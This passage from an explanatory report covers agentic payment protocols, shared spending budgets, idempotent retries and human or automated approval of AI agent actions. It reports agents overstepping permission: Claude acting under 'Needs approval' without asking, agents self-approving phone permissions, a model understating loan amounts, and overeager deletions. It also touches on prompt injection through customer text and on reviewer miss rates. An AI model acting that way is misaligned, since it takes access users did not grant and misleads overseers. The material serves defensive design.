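Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the way to define a user's consent and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as the way to prove it. Verifiable Intent is a signed record of what a user authorized. Banks, card networks and merchants can check it without relying on one another's logs. They can use it to settle two of the questions in a dispute: what the user authorized and whether the agent stayed within that authorization.

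A purchase can pass every check and still not be what the user wanted. Suppose the manager asks for a printer that takes the shop's four-inch labels. The agent misreads a product page and drafts a mandate for a model that takes only two-inch labels. The trusted surface correctly displays the model's name and price, and the manager, who doesn't know the model numbers, approves the purchase.

AP2's specification says that verified mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and each of the other parties saw, which is a more modest claim than the name "Verifiable Intent" suggests. Showing what the manager wanted would also require the original request, the product page and the agent's summary. These records are less conclusive, because people change their minds and requests are often vague. They may also contain private information, so AP2 keeps the conversation away from merchants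 and payment companies.

| Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the manager approve this purchase? | The signed mandate and the record of the fingerprint check |
| Did the agent stay within the limits? | The open and closed mandates, compared by ordinary code |
| Did PackRight sell what it promised? | PackRight's signed checkout and the delivered printer |
| Was it the printer the manager wanted? | The original request and what the agent told the manager |

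A more detailed mandate brings the authorization closer to what the user wants. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limits, so a mandate could include "prints four-inch labels". PackRight would then need reliable product data and code that can interpret the condition. For a single printer, it is easier to show the label width next to the price on the trusted surface.

### Schemes from Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and Coinbase

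OpenAI and the payment company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. When a user confirms a purchase in the agent's application, the application requests a Shared Payment Token, which is valid for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The seller charges the token through Stripe, which enforces the limits. The protocol is simpler than AP2 because fewer parties have to check signed documents, but the limits depend on the application recording the user's decision correctly.

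Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, a shopping agent signs its web requests so that shops that block bots can recognize it as legitimate. *Protocol Deep Dive* contrasts this with AP2, which also describes what the user authorized and under what conditions. Because a legitimate agent can still order the wrong printer, Visa combines the protocol with payment tokens whose limits restrict what the agent can spend. Mastercard's Agent Pay similarly gives a registered agent its own token for a user's card, and Verifiable Intent adds the signed record.

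x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, is for payments between machines, such as an agent paying one cent for a weather report. Its name comes from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent requests the report, and the server replies with a price and an address for the money. The agent's wallet signs a transfer of that amount, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and the agent repeats its request with the signed transfer attached. The server has the transfer recorded on a blockchain and returns the report.

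| Scheme | What someone signs | Who enforces the limit | Who bears a disputed charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The merchant signs the checkout. The user, or the agent's provider, signs the mandates. An agent acting alone also signs the final purchase. | Credential provider, card network, merchant and its processor | Depends on the payment method's rules; the mandates are evidence |
| Shared Payment Token | No separate mandate from the user; the application requests a limited token | Stripe | Depends on card rules; the seller handles the dispute |
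| Visa | The agent signs its requests to the shop | Visa and the card's bank, through the token | Depends on card rules |
| Mastercard | The user signs a record of what the agent may do | Mastercard and the card's bank, through the token | Depends on card rules |
| x402 | The agent's wallet signs an exact transfer | The wallet, before it signs | The payer, unless the seller gives a refund |

In ordinary online card payments, the merchant usually bears the loss from a fraudulent charge. If the cardholder's bank authenticated the buyer, the loss usually moves to the bank. These rules don't clearly cover an agent that had permission to shop but bought the wrong thing. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A manager who told an agent to buy a printer would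 struggle to argue that the agent had no authority.

AP2 leaves disputes for others to resolve, so a mandate doesn't by itself shift a loss from one party to another. A mandate can also hurt the user. Without one, the manager might persuade the bank that the charge was a mistake, but a signed approval for that exact model gives PackRight a strong defense. The manager can still dispute the charge if the printer never arrives, and otherwise has to rely on PackRight's return policy.

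The differences matter less for x402 while payments stay at a cent. But a fault that repeats a one-cent request a million times costs $10,000, and there is no card company to ask for a refund. So an agent's wallet should have a total budget and hold only as much money as the owner can afford to lose.

The card schemes overlap, and a merchant may have to support several. McConvey (2026) reported in September that Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were trying to make their agentic protocols work together.

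### What consumer agents require in late 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, together with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It lets dots, OpenAI's personal agents, pay without access to the card number. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase. At launch, only some US ChatGPT Pro subscribers could use the wallet.

A ChatGPT Wallet user adds a card once. Before each payment, the wallet shows the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and the user confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* explains that the card network then supplies a token that works in the shop's existing checkout. OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits, product categories and time periods within which an agent can buy more freely, but the first release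 doesn't include these settings.

| Service | What the user has to do | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | Approve each purchase with a security check | Planned |
| Meta's Muse | Approve each purchase with a similar check | Not described in launch coverage of ChatGPT Wallet |
| Gemini's task mode | Sometimes complete the final click | Google advertises spending caps |
| Walmart's agent profiles | Approve each purchase by default | Optional, with $50, $100 and $200 as examples |

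Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) is the source for the comparison with Muse, and Newsroom America is the source for the caps in Gemini. In October, Walmart announced that each agent gets a separate profile in the customer's account, so its purchases are easy to tell from the customer's own. The Polish report *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) adds that Walmart may ask for approval even for purchases within the limit, and that its rules forbid agents from changing payment methods.

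A seller can refuse to deal with an agent even when the agent has a valid payment token. Amazon has blocked Muse, and Engadget reports that Delta and United Airlines ban purchases by agents.

Requiring approval for every purchase matches what most people currently want. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites an Okta survey in which 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it, and 31% said they were likely to. Among early adopters, 62% were willing. If more users stop reviewing each purchase, spending limits will have to work without that check.

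### Two agents and one budget

Suppose the manager gives an agent $200 to buy one printer, and the agent starts two helpers to search different suppliers. Each helper finds a suitable printer for $90. Both check the budget before either has bought anything, and both place an order. The shop now has two printers for $180, which is within the budget, so a spending limit alone would not have prevented the duplicate order.

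If each printer costs $180, the shop also overspends:

| Time | Helper 1 | Helper 2 | Recorded spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads the record: $0 spent | | $0 |
| 10:00:01 | | Reads the record: $0 spent | $0 |
| 10:00:02 | Buys a printer for $180 | | $180 |
| 10:00:03 | | Buys a printer for $180 | $360 |

As with two simultaneous refunds on one order, the fault is the gap between checking the record and changing it. The remedy is to reserve part of the budget before buying, in one indivisible step. If B is the budget, S what the agents have spent, R what they have reserved and x the new price, ordinary code does the following:

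if S + R + x ≤ B, then set R to R + x; otherwise refuse

A second count does the same for the number of printers. In a database such as PostgreSQL, one command can handle both, with the amounts in cents:

```sql
UPDATE budget
SET reserved_cents = reserved_cents + 18000,
    reserved_items = reserved_items + 1
WHERE task = 'label-printer'
  AND spent_cents + reserved_cents + 18000 <= 20000
  AND bought_items + reserved_items + 1 <= 1;
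```

If both helpers send this command at the same moment, the database runs one after the other, and the first command changes the row. The second command changes nothing because $180 + $180 is more than $200 and the only printer is already reserved, so the code refuses that purchase. After a successful payment, the code moves the reservation to the spending record. If the payment company confirms that the payment failed, the code cancels the reservation.

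The manager could instead give each helper its own budget of $100. Together they could never overspend, but neither could buy a $180 printer. They might also still buy two cheaper printers. A shared reservation is more flexible, as long as neither helper has another way to pay.

AP2's rule for a total budget comes close to this. A verifier adds the requested amount to the earlier payments, compares the sum with the maximum, and updates the total after approving the payment. But the text doesn't require these to be one step. The manager's mandate may also allow cards from two credential providers, and unless they share a record, each provider knows only about its own payments. Version 0.2 also doesn't define how one shopping agent passes a mandate to another. The company that runs the helpers therefore has to keep the shared budget itself.

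### Retrying a purchase that timed out

A single agent can also buy the same item twice. Suppose the first helper orders a printer and PackRight charges the card, but the reply gets lost and the helper receives only a timeout. If the helper repeats the order and PackRight treats it as a new order, the shop pays for two printers.

To prevent this, the code creates an identifier for the purchase before the first attempt, saves it and sends it with every retry:

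1. The code reserves $180 and one printer under the identifier `printer-7f3a`.
2. It sends the order with that identifier. PackRight records the identifier and charges the card, but the reply doesn't arrive.
3. The code sends the same order with the same identifier.
4. PackRight finds the identifier in its records and returns the original result without charging the card again.
5. The code moves the reservation to the spending record.

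The retry uses the existing reservation. The code would refuse a new one because the printer budget is already reserved.

The identifier helps less when the model rewrites the order, as it might with a refund that timed out:

| Second attempt | Identifier | Likely result without a reservation |
|---|---|---|
| The same order | Same | One printer |
| The same order | New | Two printers |
| Model B from PackRight | New | Two printers |
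| Model B from PackRight | Same | PackRight may return the old result or report an error |
| Model A from another supplier | Same or new | Two printers, because the other supplier has no record of the first order |

AP2 has a similar weakness. The checkout's fingerprint could help a payment processor recognize a repeated payment, but only if the agent sends the same signed checkout again. If the agent asks PackRight for a new one, the fingerprint changes even when the cart is identical, because AP2 calls for signatures that contain a random element.

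Ordinary code, rather than the model, should therefore create the identifier, attach it to the purchase that the manager approved, and handle retries without having the model write the order again. The reservation covers the cases that the identifier misses. While the outcome of the first order is unknown, the $180 and the one printer stay reserved, so the code also refuses orders for model B or from the other supplier.

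This can leave the agent stuck while the price of the second printer goes up. The code can ask PackRight or the payment company about `printer-7f3a`, and it should cancel the reservation only when one of them confirms that the order failed and can no longer go through. Cancelling it automatically after ten minutes would bring the problem back, because a slow payment might succeed later. A user of ChatGPT Wallet can face the same uncertainty, since an approved payment doesn't always mean the shop has accepted the order. OpenAI advises customers to look for the retailer's confirmation.

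## Human approval of access

ChatGPT Wallet requires a person to confirm each purchase. Other agents ask for approval before they send an email, delete a file or run a command. Approval gives the agent a permission it didn't have before, so it is a source of authority, like a role or a token. But it does little to justify the action if the person didn't understand the request or had no right to grant it.

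### Connecting an account, allowing a call and widening a grant

Zhou and Zhang define a grant as part of a user's authority that the user passes to an agent under stated conditions. An approval, in their terms, either permits one sensitive operation or expands the grant. For the manager's email assistant, the possibilities look like this:

| What the manager approves | What it covers | When it ends |
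|---|---|---|
| Connecting the mail account | Everything the scopes on the consent page allow | When the manager disconnects the account |
| A single call | One message to Alice | When the assistant has sent it |
| A wider grant | Reading the calendar as well, from now on | When the manager withdraws it |

Many approval prompts combine a question about a single call with an option to grant wider access. If the manager clicks "Always allow" when asked about one message, the assistant may send any number of others that the manager has not seen.

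A request for wider access is easier to judge if it names only the missing permission. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that refuses an agent's request and then displays the permission that would let it succeed if retried. Because permissions can overlap, revoking one may not remove all the access it covered. If a user has granted access to October's calendar and later to the whole autumn, revoking the later permission leaves October open.

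### Who is actually approving

An approval counts only if the approver has the authority to give it. A customer who types "I approve" can't authorize an $80 refund. Zhou and Zhang point out that restricting an answer to "yes" or "no" doesn't help, since one word from the wrong source can still release confidential data.

An agent that operates a phone by tapping the screen can tap "Allow" on a permission pop-up meant for the phone's owner, so that no person approves the access. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested instructions for such agents to work out whether the task needed the permission before responding. The most detailed instructions nearly eliminated unnecessary grants, but with them the agents also refused many permissions that their tasks needed.

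*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reports tests of five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes used a tool without asking. For example, it created an email draft and said afterward that it had inferred permission from the user's request. Users couldn't turn this off without blocking the tool.

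### A poor and a good request for an $80 refund

Suppose customer 377 writes that the teapot in order 1128 arrived with a broken spout and asks for the $80 back. The support agent may refund only $50, so a member of staff has to decide. A poor prompt would be:

```
Support agent wants to use issue_refund.
[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Deny]
```

A good one gives the action, the object, the recipient, the amount and the duration:

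```
Refund $80.00 for order 1128?

Item       Teapot, delivered December 3
Paid       $80.00 (refunded so far: $0.00)
Goes to    Card used for the order, ending 4417
Customer   "The spout is broken." No photo.
Reason     Above the agent's $50 limit
Covers     This one refund, until 4 p.m. today
Undo       Not possible once the money has moved

[Refund $80.00]   [Refuse this amount]   [Refuse any refund]
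```

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, recommend showing people whether an action is reversible and letting them reject either that action or the whole approach. The shop needs both options, because if people could reject only the single action, an agent denied an $80 refund might issue a $50 refund without approval.

As with the rule on refunds, these details must come from the shop's own records. If the model wrote the summary, hostile text in the customer's message could make a suspicious refund look routine.

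### Binding the approval to the refund

The approval must then apply to exactly what the staff member saw. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had approved an action, only for the agent to do something different. The shop can prevent this as follows:

1. Ordinary code freezes the request, including the order, recipient, amount, expiry time and a unique number, and computes a fingerprint, h = SHA-256(request).
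2. A signed-in member of staff sees a prompt built from that frozen request.
3. If the person approves, the code stores h with the person's name.
4. Before paying, the refund tool computes the fingerprint of the call it received. It pays only if the fingerprint matches an unused, unexpired approval and the order still qualifies. It marks the approval as used in the same step.

If the agent substitutes another card, the fingerprint no longer matches. If it repeats the call, the approval has already been used. If a colleague has refunded $30 in the meantime, the tool rejects the call because $80 more would exceed the price paid. SUDP, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, also has a credential broker carry out the approved operation instead of the agent.

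Binding an approval to a particular proposal doesn't help if the proposal's description is false. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that binds approvals this way. In tests with loan requests and a simulated reviewer that approved everything, a fixed check stopped all 41 payments that the model had declared to be over the limit. But the system still paid seven loans for which the model had declared less than the amount requested. This is another reason to take the amount from the shop's records.

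### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic has published the best-known figures on approval, all from its coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's May 2026 article on containment gives the approval rate, and its 2025 article gives the sandboxing figure. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives the numbers used to compare new and experienced users, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the test of the automated reviewer.

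| Figure | What Anthropic counted | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Users approve about 93% of permission prompts | Answers to prompts | Whether users read them, and whether the approved actions did harm |
| Sandboxing cut prompts by 84% | Prompts during Anthropic's internal use | Whether harm fell, and whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully |
| Experienced users auto-approve about twice as often but interrupt more | Sessions with full auto-approval (about 20% for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions) and turns with an interruption (about 5% and 9%) | Whether people interrupt in time to prevent harm |
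| An automated reviewer catches about 83% of overeager actions | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Actions that nobody noticed and so never entered the test |

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 93 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 93. The rise in interruptions is also ambiguous. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's study, describes interruptions as a way to give feedback, so many of them may be unrelated to safety. With only 52 cases, the reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be between about 70% and 90%.

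Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested whether 1,053 paid testers would notice a dangerous request. During a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

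The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own projects. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its reviewer does better than people. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were the same throughout.

In ordinary use, the approval rate had reached 97% by August, but users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. People may reject a plan because they dislike the design, not because it is dangerous. Even so, the 39% rejection rate suggests that they read infrequent requests written in plain language.

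### Independent studies of users

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain higher privileges. These answers are self-reported, and the experiment with paid testers gives some reason to discount them.

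In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

| Design | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The participant decides on every action | 59.6% |
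| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the participant | 53.9% |
| The participant sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 39.6% |

The model in the second design referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so they made those mistakes themselves. Some of the mistakes were probably deliberate. Most participants let the agent make an unrequested but fairly harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight. More worryingly, 35% of those who decided on every action let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet.

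These participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they saw only 18 requests, each in plain language. Neither study followed people through months of real work.

### Fixed boundaries and stored preferences

A sandbox replaces most approval prompts with a fixed boundary. Anthropic made this boundary stricter in Claude Cowork because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands. A fixed boundary doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it doesn't prevent harm inside it, such as an agent deleting files in the user's work folder.

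Participants in Yan's study who stored their preferences in advance still left most decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that these rules referred back to them. They approved more often than people without rules did, and the reason is unclear. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but writing them took up most of the time saved.

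Stored rules can also be much too broad. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that many of these rules allowed any command in practice. Software also has to identify which tools a rule covers. When Yan had a model sort tools into categories such as spending and deleting, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have.

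### Predicting what the user would choose

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data they would share with an agent's tools in various scenarios. They trained a system to predict each person's answers from that person's earlier choices and those of similar people. Its predictions were 85.1% accurate overall, and its confident predictions were 94.4% accurate. Without a person's earlier choices, accuracy fell to 66.9%.

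An error rate of about one in seven is too high for bank details but may be acceptable for a clothing size. The study also covered only data sharing in imagined situations, not payments or deletions. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, not a stable preference, so a system that learned from real clicks could learn to approve requests that tired users had stopped reading.

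### An automated reviewer

In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of tools, because either could lead it to a bad decision. A fast filter checks each action, and the model reasons about only those the filter flags. This second check cuts false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary calls, but raises the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

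In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Its error rate depends heavily on the test:

| Test of auto mode | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
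| 1,000 invented data leaks | 5.7% | not tested |
| The dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% | not tested |
| 253 actions after deliberately vague requests | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). BestHub summarizes the results in *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The researchers gave Claude Code requests that left the target or the risk unclear, such as cleaning up branches or canceling a job. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the reviewer, because auto mode lets some kinds of action through without review. Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since the April test, but vague requests are common in real work.

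A reviewer that reads only the command can also miss what the command does. `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but a project's own settings can make it delete the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that runs each command in a copy of the workspace. A model then compares the observed effects with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. On tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks.

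This works for files but not for the shop's refunds, because nobody can try a payment and then restore the earlier state. Auto mode also trusts the user's request, as Progent and ToolFence do, so it is a poor fit for the support agent.

### Should a person confirm irreversible actions?

The case against confirmation is that it adds little protection and gives people a false sense of safety. Participants in Yan's study reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least. An agent working overnight has to wait for approval until someone wakes up, and people who tire of prompts turn them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled. A person adds even less protection if an automated reviewer has already checked the action. The paid testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed.

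The case for confirmation is that even an inattentive person can be worth the cost when the possible loss is large. Participants who decided on every action in Yan's study needed about eight seconds for each, which costs about seven cents at $30 an hour. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that staff are no more alert than the paid testers. The average loss that each confirmation prevents is then:

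| Loss if the harmful action goes through | Person alone | Person after an automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | less than 1 cent | almost nothing |
| $10,000 | $1.36 | 6 cents |
| $100,000 | $13.60 | 57 cents |

An approval prompt costs more than it saves when $50 is at stake, but at $100,000 it is worth the expense even after an automated review. The PocketOS deletion belonged in the bottom half of this table, and asking a person to approve it would have taken seconds. Anthropic is confident in auto mode but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

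So a person should confirm actions that are both irreversible and expensive, and very little else, because each unnecessary prompt makes people less alert to the important ones. The shop's $50 threshold is lower than this calculation supports, unless many of the larger claims are dishonest. In that case, staff are also judging whether the customer's story is true, which is more useful than checking for agent errors.

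The confirmation should not replace fixed limits. Even with a manager's approval, the refund tool should refuse to pay more than the customer spent. As in Anthropic's experiment, the shop can also occasionally slip in a test request that staff ought to refuse. If they approve most of these, the shop should send them fewer requests or lower the amount they can approve.
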